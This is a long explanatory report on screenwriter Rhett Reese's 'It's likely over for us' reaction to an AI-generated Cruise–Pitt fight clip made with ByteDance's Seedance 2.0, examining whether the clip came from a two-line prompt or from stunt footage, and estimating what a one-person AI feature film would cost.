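# Rhett Reese's "It's likely over for us": a screenwriter's reaction to the AI-made Cruise–Pitt fight clip

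## What Reese wrote and the clip he was answering

On February 10, 2026, the Irish film director Ruairí Robinson posted a 15-second video on X in which Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fight on a ruined rooftop. Neither actor took part. Robinson had made the footage with Seedance 2.0, a video generator that TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, had just released. Rhett Reese, one of the writers of *Deadpool & Wolverine*, shared the clip and wrote, "I hate to say it. It's likely over for us."

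Over the next few days Reese explained himself in further posts and then in a newspaper interview. He thought one person at a computer would soon be able to make a film indistinguishable from Hollywood's, and that a great many people who make films for a living would lose their careers. Newspapers from Los Angeles to Hong Kong printed his original ten words, and plenty of people laughed at them. His wording matters because some of the argument since then has been about things he did not quite say.

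### The clip

Reports differ by a day on the date of Robinson's post. Kotaku, a video-game news site, gives February 10. *Viral AI video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt leaves Hollywood flabbergasted* (Stenzel, 2026), a report for *Entertainment Weekly*, gives the Tuesday of that week, which was also February 10. The copy of the post in ARY News' *Brad Pitt vs Tom Cruise goes viral and Hollywood is terrified* (2026) is dated February 11. Time zones probably account for the difference, because late Tuesday in California is already Wednesday in Dublin and Karachi.

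Robinson's caption began, "This was a 2 line prompt in seedance 2." In other words, Robinson claimed to have generated the whole clip from two lines of typed instructions. The caption then joked that if the "hollywood is cooked guys" were right, maybe they were cooked too, and ended with "idk" ("I don't know"). "Cooked" is slang for finished, and the "guys" are presumably the enthusiasts who announce the death of the film industry each time a new AI tool comes out. Robinson seems to have meant that a tool able to replace a film crew could make the enthusiasts redundant as well. The A.V. Club's *Deadpool & Wolverine writer thinks Hollywood's "over"* quotes the caption in full.

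Not much happens in the clip. The two men start at opposite ends of a balcony, then trade punches and duck until Cruise ends the fight with a roundhouse kick, according to the entertainment site mxdwn. People were struck by how polished it looked. The sweeping camera, choreographed-looking blows, score and full set of sound effects reminded the reporter for The New York Times' *Why an A.I. Video of Tom Cruise Battling Brad Pitt Spooked Hollywood* (2026) of a big-budget film. The setting is less clear. The Times reporter saw a crumbling rooftop, Stenzel saw a Los Angeles overpass, and the critic at The A.V. Club saw "a gray void".

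Robinson later posted several more videos of the same pair, and the press has often confused them with the first. In one, the fake Pitt accuses the fake Cruise of killing Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender, and Cruise answers that Epstein knew too much about "our Russia operations". In others the two stars fight a robot, or Pitt faces a "zombie ninja" with a sword. The Times' *Why an Irish film-maker's AI Epstein video has Hollywood terrified* (2026) treats the Epstein video as the one that was made from two lines of text and caused the alarm. RTÉ (2026), the Irish public broadcaster, likewise shows the Epstein post beside its account of the clip that worried Hollywood. Stenzel, who wrote within days of the event, distinguishes the two videos and says that the first, which has no dialogue, carried the two-line caption and was the one Reese shared.

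Robinson is an experienced filmmaker from Dublin, aged 48, who works mostly in science fiction. His short film *Fifty Percent Grey* earned an Oscar nomination, and he later directed the feature *The Last Days on Mars*. He told The Times that he had made the Epstein video "as a dumb joke" and that his first reaction to the result was "Oh shit." He also said he wanted to jolt the industry, because many people in it had their "heads in the sand". He gave the example of a Marvel film whose effects artists spend seven months simulating a tidal wave when a prompt could produce something comparable in minutes. On X he also alleged that streaming services were already using AI in their shows without telling viewers. Robinson was much more mischievous than Reese, who made the clip famous, but the two held fairly similar views about where things were heading.

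### Seedance 2.0 and how a text-to-video model works

ByteDance launched Seedance 2.0 in China that week for users of Jianying, its video-editing app, and planned to offer it abroad through CapCut, another of its apps. TechSpot, a technology site, reported that the tool could generate 15-second clips, so Robinson's fight clip was apparently as long as the tool then allowed. An earlier version, out for less than two months, had provoked little anger. ByteDance aimed the new one at professionals and promised that users could control the result like a true "director".

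Text-to-video models generate video from a written description alone. Most use a process called diffusion, which Newsday, the Long Island newspaper, explains with a picture of a cat. The program starts with random visual noise, like the static on an untuned television, and removes a little at a time. A vague oval and two triangles appear, then gradually become a body and a pair of ears. To train the program, engineers add noise to an enormous number of real images with descriptions attached, and adjust the program until it is good at working out what the noise covers. It can then start from pure noise and a sentence, and remove the noise in the same way to produce a new image that fits the sentence.

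A video model has to do the same for many frames together, which is harder because a face has to remain the same face from one frame to the next, and a punch that starts in one frame has to land in a later one. The program has learned from existing footage what a fight scene tends to look like, including how the camera moves, and it produces a likely example. The usual design uses no camera and no three-dimensional model of a body.

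Seedance 2.0's website describes a tool that combines text with images, video and audio, as RTÉ noted. Generating a video from text plus supplied material is called reference-to-video, or video-to-video when the material is footage. This is much easier for the program, because footage of a fight already contains the choreography and camera moves. Robinson's caption mentioned only the two-line prompt, and within ten days sceptics were asking whether he had used anything else.

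### Reese's posts

Reese wrote on all three *Deadpool* films, the violent Marvel comedies with Ryan Reynolds, and on *Now You See Me: Now You Don't*. *Viral AI video of Brad Pitt fighting Tom Cruise shakes Hollywood*, Davies's report for the *Los Angeles Times*, also lists him as a producer and adds *Zombieland* to his credits. He had therefore spent years around expensive studio action films when he later called the clip "professional", and as a screenwriter he also had something to lose from AI-made films.

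*Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt AI fight video prompts warning from screenwriter*, in The Express Tribune, dates the first post, with the ten words, to February 11. The post gave no reasons, but Reese explained himself the same day, after a fan told him that the video "looks like shit". He predicted that "in next to no time" a single person would be able to sit down at a computer and make a movie "indistinguishable from what Hollywood now releases," but he did not defend the clip. Most of the later argument concerns this prediction.

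Reese added a qualification in the same reply that headlines tended to drop. He wrote that the film "will suck" if the person at the computer is no good, but "will be tremendous" if that person has "Christopher Nolan's talent and taste", and he expected someone like that to turn up quickly. Nolan, the director of *Inception* and *Oppenheimer*, stands here for the rare filmmaker who is both very skilled and very popular. So Reese expected AI to supply the polish that now takes a crew and a budget, but he expected the talent to still come from the filmmaker and the gap between good and bad filmmakers to stay the same.

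In another post, Reese wrote that Hollywood has long been a "gatekeeper that keeps young/poor people away from creative levers." He said young people with no money who want to impress Hollywood will use tools like these, that there will be "young Chris Nolans" among them, and that "amazing stuff will result." The Express Tribune places this post shortly after his forecast, which would put it before his clarification.

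On its own, the gatekeeper post is almost cheerful. It is a little at odds with "over for us", though, because the newcomer in it is still trying to impress Hollywood, which implies that Hollywood still exists. Perhaps Reese imagined the studios surviving as buyers and distributors while the people who now work for them lost their jobs. Or he may have been thinking aloud, without checking one post against another.

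*Hollywood Watchdog Slams Seedance 2.0, Deadpool Screenwriter Warns "It's Over"* (Strange, 2026), a newsletter item of February 13, reports that Reese clarified his forecast because people on social media had begun to read it as resigned or even favourable to AI. He wrote that he was "not at all excited about AI encroaching into creative endeavors" and was "terrified". People he loved were facing the loss of careers they loved, and he was at risk himself. He said he had not meant "It's over" to sound "cavalier or flippant", leaving out the "likely" from his original post. The clip had both impressed and scared him because it was "so professional". His "glass half empty view" was that Hollywood was about to be "revolutionized/decimated".

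Reese ended his clarification by saying that anyone who truly thinks the clip is "unimpressive slop" has nothing to worry about. "But I'm shook," he added. Slop is a dismissive word for carelessly made AI-generated material. The line is partly a jab at his critics, but it can also be read literally, as a concession that his fear depends on how good he thinks the clip is and that people who disagree have no reason to share it.

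The New York Times published its interview with Reese on February 16. Reese said the clip had sent a "cold shiver" up his spine and was "nothing short of terrifying" for people who had given their lives to the industry. He added, "I could just see it costing jobs all over the place."

He then gave a reason that was not in the widely reported posts. Having an AI write a screenplay would be cheaper than having Reese write one, he said, and "that's where the terror comes from." If he had a magic wand that could make AI go away, "at least in the creative field", he would wave it. The remark about price has had far less attention than the forecast, but it deserves more because it describes a different danger. The forecast has an outsider with a computer competing with the studios, while the interview describes a studio saving money by using AI instead of a writer, which requires no AI-generated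 video.

Reese seems to have added little in public since. In a mocking piece for the entertainment site Pajiba on February 20, *The Tom Cruise & Brad Pitt AI Fight Video Was a Sham*, Redmond (2026) noted that Reese had not yet responded to the doubts about how Robinson had made the clip. The Times quoted Reese's February forecast in its interview with Robinson the following month. Later in the year, a Newsday guide to AI in entertainment used the word "terrifying" from the New York Times interview and credited it to "one filmmaker".

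### How the line spread

*The Hollywood Reporter*, one of the industry's two main trade papers, picked up Reese's comments early, and other sites took them from its report. On February 13 *The Guardian* ran a story with "It's over for us" in the headline, leaving out Reese's "likely". The South China Morning Post's *Hollywood shaken by Brad Pitt-Tom Cruise fight video made with Chinese AI* carried the *Los Angeles Times* report to readers in Hong Kong and shortened the quotation further, to "over for us".

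The Associated Press story is almost entirely about copyright and consent. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA had both condemned Seedance 2.0, and ByteDance had promised stronger safeguards. Reese gets one paragraph, with his surname spelled "Rheese". Yet the version that *Fortune* published on February 16, *Top Hollywood screenwriter warns TikTok's new tool is at the gates* (Ortutay, 2026), has Reese in its headline, along with all ten of his words. He was an easy choice for an editor because he had famous credits and sounded frightened, while the organisations had issued statements in legal language.

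Reported view counts for the clip vary by date but are broadly consistent. TVBEurope, a trade site for broadcasters, reported over one million. TheWrap's *MPA Demands Seedance 2.0 Halt 'Infringing Activity' After Viral AI Video*, a report on the studios' statement that Thursday, gave 1.2 million. Stenzel gave 1.4 million on Friday evening, and TheWrap's *ByteDance Is Hollywood's Latest AI Boogeyman* gave 1.7 million the following week. Deseret News (2026) reported "millions of views" as early as Friday, which is too many for the clip alone, but the Epstein video had passed 3 million by that evening, so its figure may include both.

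Reese's effect on the headlines is easier to see than his effect on the view count. The Week's *Pitt vs. Cruise*, a digest of press coverage, says that the clip went viral when he reposted it. That is possible, since he shared it within about a day. But the Epstein video, which he had not shared, drew roughly twice as many views. Robinson's videos could evidently find an audience without him, though some of the Epstein video's viewers had no doubt come from the fight clip.

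Much of the reaction was ridicule. The A.V. Club called the clip "another crappy AI video" and asked what would become of "Hollywood's least creative filmmakers", meaning Reese. According to Redmond, the joke that stuck was that of course the man who writes *Deadpool* would feel threatened by 15 seconds of punching. The insult implies that the clip imitates the most formulaic thing Hollywood makes and so threatens only the people who make formulaic things. Others were unimpressed but milder. Heather Anne Campbell, a writer and executive producer on the animated series *Rick and Morty*, told The New York Times that she had seen nothing good from Seedance yet and was not worried about her job.

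The mockery also confused who had said what. When doubts about the prompt surfaced, The A.V. Club's *Hollywood uncooked* looked back on a week in which "Oscar-nominees and Marvel screenwriters alike" had declared their business "cooked" and their careers "over". The Oscar nominee can only be Robinson. "Cooked" was his word, but his caption had made fun of people who say such things, and had qualified the word with an "if" and a "maybe".

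Some critics made a more serious complaint, that the alarm was nothing new. TheWrap compared it with the panic over Sora 2, the video generator that OpenAI released in September 2025, which had also filled social media with recognisable stars and characters. The A.V. Club cited an older example from Joe Russo, who directed several of Marvel's *Avengers* films with his brother and sits on the boards of AI companies. Four years earlier, Russo had imagined a viewer at home stopping a film to ask an AI version of Tom Cruise how he had shot the scene. "It's over at that point, right?" he told the trade paper *Variety*. The A.V. Club accused Reese of repeating a line that AI's promoters had been using for years. That criticism is fair as to the content of his forecast, but Russo had a stake in the technology, while Reese wished it would go away.

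The Daily Beast's *Tom Cruise vs. Brad Pitt AI Fight Is Hollywood's Worst Nightmare* called the clip the biggest film of the weekend and agreed with Reese that a talented filmmaker without money would eventually make real art with such a tool. Reactions on X ranged from "It's over" to "Let me know when they can do this at scale," according to No Film School's *Viral AI Fight Between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt Sparks Alarm*. The second remark, from someone the site does not name, is the main objection to Reese's forecast.

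### The argument, step by step

Reese never set out his reasoning in one place. Put in order, the posts and the interview come to roughly this:

1. A tiny prompt produced footage that a working Hollywood writer found professional.
2. Whole films will follow soon. One person at a computer will make a movie that viewers cannot tell from a studio release.
3. Somebody with great talent will be among the people using the tool, the result will be very good, and audiences will watch it.
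4. Many people who now make films in Hollywood will therefore lose their careers.

The first step is something that happened, or that Robinson said had happened. The second is the forecast, and it is a large one, since a two-hour film is as long as 480 of Robinson's clips. The third is in one way the least demanding, since it needs only one gifted person among all those who try. Reese wrote "tremendous" and "amazing" and seems to have assumed that audiences would watch, though he did not say so.

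The argument is missing a step between the third and the fourth. A brilliant film by an unknown 22-year-old would put a costume designer in Burbank out of work only if audiences spent their limited hours on the new films instead of the old kind, or if studios copied the method and let their crews go. Reese probably had both in mind. His remark about the price of a screenplay is a version of the second. A person could reject the forecast entirely and still accept that part of the job claim, because a studio could replace its writers with software and go on filming real actors on real sets.

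How much Reese was claiming depends on three imprecise phrases, the first of which is "us". KinoCheck's *Tom Cruise Fights Brad Pitt* took it to mean Hollywood's creative minds. In the interview, Reese spoke of "all of us who work in the industry", which includes drivers and accountants, and in the clarification he was thinking of friends and himself. These groups face different risks. The clip needed no stunt performers, camera crew or expensive stars, but someone still had to come up with the fight between Cruise and Pitt.

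"Over" could mean that the studios close, that they continue with far fewer people, or only that they lose control over who gets to make a film that looks expensive. Reese's own gloss, "revolutionized/decimated", covers two of these. A revolutionized industry might employ as many people as before, though perhaps different ones, while a decimated industry would employ fewer. His gatekeeper post fits "revolutionized" better, and his interview fits "decimated" better. Whichever he meant, he described it in the original post as "likely".

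Reese gave no date for "in next to no time". The Daily Beast, which took his side, wrote that AI tools might be turning out films on a par with the studios' in "mere years (if not months)", which could mean anything from late 2026 to the 2030s. For a screenwriter, that difference is most of a career. Reese was more specific about the standard AI would have to meet. He wrote "what Hollywood *now* releases", which means the films of early 2026, even if the studios' own films have improved by the time AI matches them.

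## Whether the clip really came from a two-line prompt

Reese saw a professional-looking fight with a caption saying it came from a two-line prompt. He had no way of checking the caption, but he believed it and based his argument on it. A week later, on February 18, the writer and software developer Aron Peterson published a blog post arguing that Robinson had left something out. Peterson thought two stuntmen had performed the fight in front of a green screen and that Seedance had then turned them into Cruise and Pitt. He has also worked in film production and visual effects, and has debunked several other AI videos on his website, Shokunin Studio.

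He may well be right, because his best evidence is hard to explain any other way. But nobody has confirmed it, and the rest of his case is weaker than most people who repeated it seem to have noticed.

### Text alone, or text with footage attached

ByteDance tests Seedance 2.0 separately on text-to-video, reference-to-video and image-to-video, which animates a supplied picture. A two-line prompt for a fight scene has room for little more than who is fighting and where, so if the user supplies nothing else, the program has to generate every punch and dodge itself. If the user also attaches stunt footage, the program mainly has to change how the people and the place look.

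Users can attach up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips to their written instructions, according to ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026), posted two days after Robinson's clip. De Chen, Liyang Chen, Xin Chen and colleagues (2026) list the combinations that the model supports in the company's technical report. One of them uses a video for the movement and an image for the person, which is more or less the method Peterson suspected. ByteDance advertises this feature, and on its product page, *Seedance 2.0*, it promises "full control over performance, lighting, shadow, and camera movement" to people who supply references.

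A prompt with files attached can also be very short. One of the launch examples uses four attached pictures for the storyboard, character, scene and props, and has fewer than 50 typed words. The *Seedance 2.0 Prompt Guide*, an unofficial website, has an example closer to Robinson's clip. It uses attached pictures for two armed characters and an attached video for their movements, and sets the fight in a maple forest, all in under 30 words, or about two lines.

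So Robinson's caption and Peterson's theory could both be true. "This was a 2 line prompt" describes how much somebody typed, and a person who had also uploaded stunt footage could write it without strictly lying. The caption would still have been misleading, since nearly everyone took it to mean that the program had only those two lines to work with.

ByteDance says its model can stage a fight from text alone. One of the launch examples marked as text-to-video is a duel between two swordsmen in a bamboo forest. But its prompt is more than 100 words long and specifies the camera's slow approach, the thunder, the charge, the switch to slow motion and the splitting of a hat. The weapons clash once, whereas Robinson's clip has a sustained exchange of blows. If his clip came from two lines of text, the model generated nearly all of that exchange without instructions.

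### The green-screen footage

Peterson's main discovery was a video of two stuntmen in front of a green screen, performing what he recognised as the same fight. He wrote that he found it on Seedance's website in ten seconds, and that ByteDance had used it for a different demonstration, with a prompt asking for an anime-style battle. He then made a video that lines up the stuntmen with the fake Cruise and Pitt and, according to Kotaku, posted it on YouTube.

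If the blows match in order and timing, this is strong evidence that the clip did not come from a two-line prompt alone. A fight can go in an enormous number of ways, so a program generating one from two lines of text would be very unlikely to produce the same sequence that two stuntmen had already performed for the company that owns the program.

Other explanations for the match are possible, but they are strained. The stunt footage might have been in the model's training data, and the model might have reproduced the fight from it. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, notes that ByteDance has not disclosed what it trained the model on, so nobody outside the company can check this. But the model would have had to reproduce a whole routine in order, from a prompt that presumably did not describe it. Alternatively, somebody might have fed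 Robinson's finished clip into Seedance and asked for stuntmen on a green screen. A date for the stunt footage would help to rule this out, but the accounts of Peterson's post don't give one. Still, it would be odd for ByteDance to make such footage and then use it as the raw material for an anime demonstration.

A bigger weakness is that the footage is hard to trace. The A.V. Club looked for it on Seedance's site but could not confirm that it was there. Links to further examples led to error pages, and the writer wondered whether the reference videos were behind a paywall. The writer also watched Peterson's side-by-side comparison and found it convincing. So more than one person has seen that the fights look alike, but the claim that the stuntmen came from ByteDance's own site rests on Peterson's word. His theory that the company staged the whole thing depends on that claim. Without it,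 the match would still suggest that somebody used stunt footage, but not that the footage came from ByteDance.

ByteDance's own tests suggest a refinement to Peterson's account. Chen and colleagues report that when evaluators asked Seedance 2.0 to copy movement from one video into a new one, the results scored an average of only 2.64 out of 5 for how well they matched the original. The rival models all scored below 2. For edits to an existing video, such as changing a character or the setting, Seedance's equivalent score was 3.79. So if the two fights match blow for blow, somebody is a little more likely to have edited the stunt footage directly than to have given it to the program as a loose guide. These scores are averages, though, and a patient user could have kept trying until one result came out close.

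### The camera, the cuts and the missed punches

Peterson was suspicious before he found the footage because the clip lacked the usual errors of AI video, which he had seen in the other Seedance demonstrations. In the passage that Redmond quotes, Peterson wrote that AI generators are "really bad at simulating realistic camera moves, especially handheld shaky cam". The clip's handheld camera movement was convincing, so he reasoned that a real camera had probably filmed something.

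That rule made sense for older models but is less reliable for this one. In ByteDance's text-to-video tests, the quality of motion in shots with advanced camera movement rose from 2.31 out of 5 for the previous version to 3.77 for Seedance 2.0. For unusual camera shots it rose from 2.08 to 3.92. The company also lists "handheld breathing effects", the slight sway of a handheld camera, among the new version's abilities, although it mentions them in connection with videos that start from an image and imitate the view in a computer game. ByteDance used its own test and recruited the evaluators, and the model did much worse on advanced camera movement when it started from an image, scoring 2.71 for motion. Still, the model has improved at the camera movement Peterson relied on, so the handheld camera is poor evidence by itself.

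Peterson also doubted that "just two prompts and thirty seconds" could produce a fight filmed from several angles, though the caption mentioned only one two-line prompt and gave no time. His explanation was that a crew had filmed the stuntmen from several positions, and that somebody had generated a separate clip for each and joined the clips together. But ByteDance says Seedance 2.0 can plan several shots itself and produce them in a single 15-second video. If that is true, the changes of angle need no stitching and are little evidence either way.

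Missed punches are part of the case. Peterson noticed that the two stars sometimes react to blows that plainly do not land. He pointed out that actors and stunt performers do this to avoid hurting each other, which AI fighters have no need to do. "A hit should always be a very clearly visible hit," he wrote, as quoted by The A.V. Club.

Pulled punches are to be expected whether or not there were stuntmen. A video generator imitates the footage it was trained on, and in filmed fights the punches mostly miss, with the camera placed to hide the gap. A model trained on thousands of such scenes should produce fighters who react to punches that don't land. The punches could also miss by accident, because the model has difficulty generating contact between bodies. In the text-to-video tests, Chen and colleagues gave Seedance 2.0 a motion score of 3.46 for physical feedback, the way things react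 when something acts on them, which was among its lower results.

That leaves Peterson's general impression that the clip was too clean, which not everybody shared. Simu Liu, who starred in Marvel's martial-arts film *Shang-Chi*, dismissed the fight as terrible by the standards of the genre, according to *AI behind viral Tom Cruise clip denounced for “massive” copyright infringement*. The clip may also have looked clean because Robinson threw away the bad ones.

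In *How Ruairi Robinson used AI to dance with death*, a shots interview about an earlier AI-made music video, Robinson said he typed in "all kinds of text prompts", ran several sessions at once in different browser tabs, saved the good shots and adjusted the prompts that failed. He then edited the footage, did some effects work and added film grain. His February caption doesn't rule out the same routine for the fight clip. A flawless clip would be suspicious as a first attempt, but less so as the best of ten. In ByteDance's tests, about one in ten of Seedance 2.0's text-to-video results got the top score for motion. If each attempt were independent and a fight were no harder than the average test, ten attempts would give roughly a two-in-three chance of at least one such result.

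### How a doubt became a debunking

Peterson was confident in his suspicion but left the question open. He wrote that the evidence "appears to show" that stuntmen were involved, and he asked Robinson and Seedance whether the input had been two lines of text or two lines plus green-screen footage and pictures of the actors' faces. "So the ball is in your court," he told them, in a passage quoted by The A.V. Club.

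Others were much less careful when they passed the story on. Kotaku reported that David Slack, a television writer, shared it on Bluesky with the summary "like most AI hype — it was a con." The A.V. Club used "con-job" in its headline, softened by "looks like", although its writer had failed to find the footage on the site. Two days after Peterson's post, Redmond called the clip a "sham" without hedging and wrote that Seedance had "faked the results to build up hype".

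Kotaku concluded that the clip was probably just face replacement and background creation on top of existing footage, which makes it sound like an ordinary deepfake. No Film School had reported early on that it was not a deepfake in the traditional sense of pasting faces onto stuntmen. But by Peterson's own account, much more than the faces was artificial. The stuntmen stood in front of a green sheet, so the ruined rooftop, the twilight and the look of the two men all came from somewhere else, which he thought was Seedance.

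The word "con" goes too far. If Peterson is right, Robinson's caption misled people about how much went into the clip, and that matters, but the AI may still have done something impressive. Many people who had found Reese's alarm ridiculous were happy to hear that he had fallen for a trick, and I suspect few of them asked what the trick would have involved.

Even if the clip had help, that wouldn't show that ByteDance organised it. The company does benefit if people believe the two-line version. It sells the model through a service called Dreamina, and Dreamina's *Create Viral Fight Scenes with Seedance AI Fight Video Generator* offers action scenes "from simple prompts" to customers with no editing experience. No Film School wrote that the clip "originated from a Chinese company" before Robinson posted it. That would fit Peterson's theory, but No Film School may only have meant that the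 software was Chinese. None of the articles that repeated the accusation produced evidence that Robinson had worked with ByteDance.

### Robinson's variants, and what nobody has answered

Robinson made more videos after the first, and they offer some clue to how he made it. According to ARY News' *Tom Cruise, Brad Pitt* (2026), the variations had different dialogue, characters and camera angles but kept the same desolate setting and core choreography. RTÉ took the new opponents, robots and zombie ninjas, as showing how simple the tool is to use.

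The repeated choreography is more interesting than the robots because text-to-video starts from fresh random noise each time, so the same two lines would normally produce a different fight on each attempt. When the fight stays the same and other things change, the model is probably following existing footage. That could be the stunt footage, but it could equally be Robinson's own first clip, because Seedance 2.0 lets users upload a video and change the characters, the action or the story. So the variants suggest that Robinson was using reference-to-video by the time he made them, but they can't show how he made the original.

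Neither Robinson nor ByteDance seems to have publicly answered Peterson's question. The Times interviewed Robinson the month after the debunking and repeated the two-line account, applying it to the Epstein video and not mentioning stuntmen. ByteDance's statement to The New York Times predated Peterson's post and covered only safeguards against misuse of copyrighted material and people's likenesses. Robinson could settle most of this by publishing the prompt and a screen recording of the session that produced the clip. But his silence doesn't prove anything. He had already received a lot of abuse for using AI, and he told The Times that the video was a joke.

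Peterson suggested that Robinson uploaded pictures of the two stars. ByteDance wrote on its launch page that anyone using a real person's portrait as a reference needed identity verification or legal permission, but the page went up after the clip did, and it is unclear how strictly the company enforced the rule in the first few days. Robinson may not have needed pictures anyway. Cruise and Pitt have been photographed and filmed so often that a model trained on enough captioned footage might produce their faces from their names.

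The obvious test is to give Seedance 2.0 a two-line prompt. In February that was difficult for most of the doubters because the model was officially available only in China, as nss magazine noted. By July, according to Adobe's *Generate videos with Seedance* (2026), users of Adobe's Firefly service could run the same model, either from text alone or with up to 12 reference files. Nobody seems to have published a careful attempt to recreate the clip from text. A fair attempt would use two invented men instead of the stars, keep the prompt to two lines, and report every result. If it succeeded, it would show only that Robinson could have made the clip that way.

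The closest thing to outside evidence comes from Arena, a website where people compare the output of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. When Chen and colleagues checked in April, Seedance 2.0 led the text-to-video ranking by 79 points, based on a preliminary 2,702 votes. On the usual reading of such scores, voters would prefer it to the runner-up, a version of Google's Veo 3.1, about 61% of the time. People with no stake in the model therefore judged it good at working from text, but their votes don't establish whether it could choreograph a 15-second fistfight from two lines.

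I would give the matching choreography more weight than all the other evidence, and it makes stunt footage the more likely explanation. The other signs Peterson noticed would fit either explanation.

### What it means for Reese

If Robinson used only text, the first step of Reese's argument holds as he understood it. One person typed a couple of sentences, and a program supplied the performers, fight, camera work, location and sound. Robinson would have contributed the idea and perhaps rejected some bad versions.

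If stunt footage guided the clip, somebody had to design and film the fight, and two performers had to learn it and carry it out. But nobody had to hire Cruise or Pitt, find or build a ruined rooftop, light it for dusk, or spend weeks adding effects. That would still be a large saving for action filmmakers, who would need a stunt team but not the set builders, lighting crew or effects artists.

Peterson's account would undermine Reese's reaction less than his critics supposed. Reese wrote that he was frightened because the clip was "so professional", in the words quoted by KinoCheck, and it looks the same however Robinson made it. The account does weaken the idea of one person alone at a computer, because that person would also need two people who can fight and somewhere to film them. That is a small production, though still far short of a studio. ByteDance has since encouraged the comparison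 in its marketing. In August, Dreamina's *Green Screen vs Seedance 2.5* (2026) compared a newer model with green-screen filming.

Stunt performers' position is also less secure than it looks. Seedance accepts any uploaded video, old or new, subject to whatever checks ByteDance applies. If Peterson is right about where the footage came from, the same two stuntmen supplied the movement for an anime battle and then for the Cruise–Pitt fight. A filmmaker who could reuse a fight filmed for somebody else in this way would not have to hire stunt performers.

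## Whether one person can make a film that looks like Hollywood's

Robinson's clip lasts 15 seconds, but Reese's forecast was about whole films. He predicted that one person would soon make a complete film that viewers couldn't tell from a studio's. By December 2026 one man had more or less managed to make a complete film alone, and it ran two and a half hours. Nobody seems to have made a whole film that passes for a studio's, although viewers already do little better than guess when they judge clips of a few seconds.

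### What would count as success

Reese didn't define his terms, so anyone testing his forecast has to choose definitions. "One person" should mean that nobody else acts, shoots, animates or edits, though the person can use any software on the market. A strict judge would also rule out hired voice actors. A whole film should run for at least about 80 minutes, since Reese was comparing it with the films studios release in cinemas.

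"Indistinguishable" is the hardest term to define. A fair test would show people the entire film, with sound, alongside a studio film of the same genre, and ask which one came from a studio. The film would pass if they did no better than chance. Genre matters a lot, because audiences for superhero films are used to computer-generated images, while a drama about a divorce depends on real faces in ordinary rooms.

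The film doesn't have to be good for Reese's forecast to come true, since he expected untalented people to make bad ones. A reviewer's complaint about dead eyes or a coat that changes colour would be evidence against him, but a complaint about the plot would not. Two years seems a generous reading of "in next to no time", and would give the forecast until February 2028.

### The arithmetic of a two-hour film

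Seedance 2.0 generates at most 15 seconds at a time, so a two-hour film would need 480 clips, or 240 with a model that generates 30 seconds. Many attempts fail. In ByteDance's tests, one in ten clips received top scores for motion, so a reasonable first guess is ten attempts for each clip kept. At that rate, the film would take 4,800 generations of 15 seconds, or 2,400 of 30 seconds.

Either way, the filmmaker pays for 72,000 seconds of video. In April, Higgsfield, which resells access to other developers' video models, charged $0.30 per second for Seedance 2.0 with sound, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. At that rate, the film would cost $21,600. With a faster version of the model, at $0.24 per second, it would cost $17,280. ByteDance's own prices may differ.

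The 30-second figure is probably too optimistic, though. Suppose a 15-second clip has a one-in-ten chance of coming out well. A 30-second clip contains two such stretches, and if they go wrong independently, both will come out well only once in a hundred attempts. The film would then take 24,000 generations and cost $216,000. A filmmaker can avoid most of that cost by repairing the bad half of a clip or extending a good one, so editing tools may matter more than the maximum clip length.

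Most filmmakers who have published their figures discarded far more than nine in ten clips. The best-documented case is *Hell Grind*, a fantasy film that Higgsfield made to demonstrate its platform. Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film* reports that the team generated 16,181 clips for the first 25 minutes and used 253 shots. At about 15 seconds per clip, that is 67 hours of footage. The film site JoBlo gives the ratio as 64 to 1, which is correct for shots. But the average shot in the film lasts six seconds, so the team also cut more than half of the footage in the clips it kept. In total, it generated 162 seconds of footage for each second that viewers see.

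KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, lists eye contact, stiff faces and continuity among the reasons for rejecting clips, and puts the cost of that first part at up to $69,000. Higgsfield's $0.30 rate would give about $73,000, which is fairly close. KOCPC's editor thought the team had unusually high standards and that others would need fewer attempts. Higgsfield also had less reason than most filmmakers to economise, since it sells generations.

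A Korean film suggests a lower rate. Ainos Studio screened the 90-minute *Steelay* in Seoul in September. *AI Filmmaking Delivers 90-Min Feature Without CG* (Cross, 2026) reports that the film consists of 13,000 generated clips of roughly 15 seconds each. Played in full, these clips would run for about 54 hours, so the studio must have cut or discarded about 35 seconds for each second it kept.

Time is harder to estimate than money. *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film* (Dean, 2026) reports that Kévin Mendiboure made a short film, *Catacombs*, by himself in 242 hours, using 3,229 generations. If those hours cover all his work, he averaged about four and a half minutes per generation. The table applies his pace and Higgsfield's price to a two-hour film at different discard rates.

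| Seconds generated per second kept | 15-second generations | Cost at $0.30 per second | Hours at Mendiboure's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no waste) | 480 | $2,160 | 36 |
| 10 | 4,800 | $21,600 | 360 |
| 36 (*Steelay*) | 17,300 | $78,000 | 1,300 |
| 162 (opening of *Hell Grind*) | 77,700 | $350,000 | 5,800 |

By the figures in the second row, one person could finish in nine 40-hour weeks. By those in the last row, it would take nearly three years, though someone running several generations at once, as Robinson has done, could finish sooner. Even the highest cost is small for a studio, but $350,000 is a lot for the penniless young filmmaker in Reese's gatekeeper post.

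### What the price leaves out

The shots in a film have to match one another, which the table doesn't take into account. Cao Yun, who works at an animation company in Hangzhou, described the problem in *Seedance 2.5来了，但行业真的准备好了吗？*, an August 20 report from the Chinese business-news site TMTPost. Her company had spent half a year on an AI-assisted animated feature for cinemas and was stuck at about 20 minutes. She said AI could produce a good-looking shot, but it was hard to guarantee that the shot would match the dozens before and after it.

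Unless the user supplies reference pictures, a video generator creates sets and costumes anew for each clip, and even with references it can get a collar or a scar slightly wrong. Makers of short dramas for phones can hide these errors with fast cutting, but cinema audiences see the same face and room on a large screen for much longer. Cao's colleagues had to make up for the generator's errors with hand-built models and repairs to finished shots.

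Her team also found that the same prompt could give a noticeably different result at a higher resolution, so a shot that worked in a cheap 720-pixel test might fail in 4K, the standard for high-end cinema. A 4K frame has nine times as many pixels as a 720-pixel one. The company eventually lowered its target from 4K to 1080 pixels to save money.

Performance also takes work, because an actor in a long scene has to remember what happened in the previous one, and somebody has to get the same effect from separate clips. According to Creative Bloq, the *Hell Grind* team did this with prompts that were often around 3,000 words long for about 15 seconds of footage. Some of that text was a standard opening about camera, lens and style, but the prompts were still far longer than the two lines in Robinson's caption.

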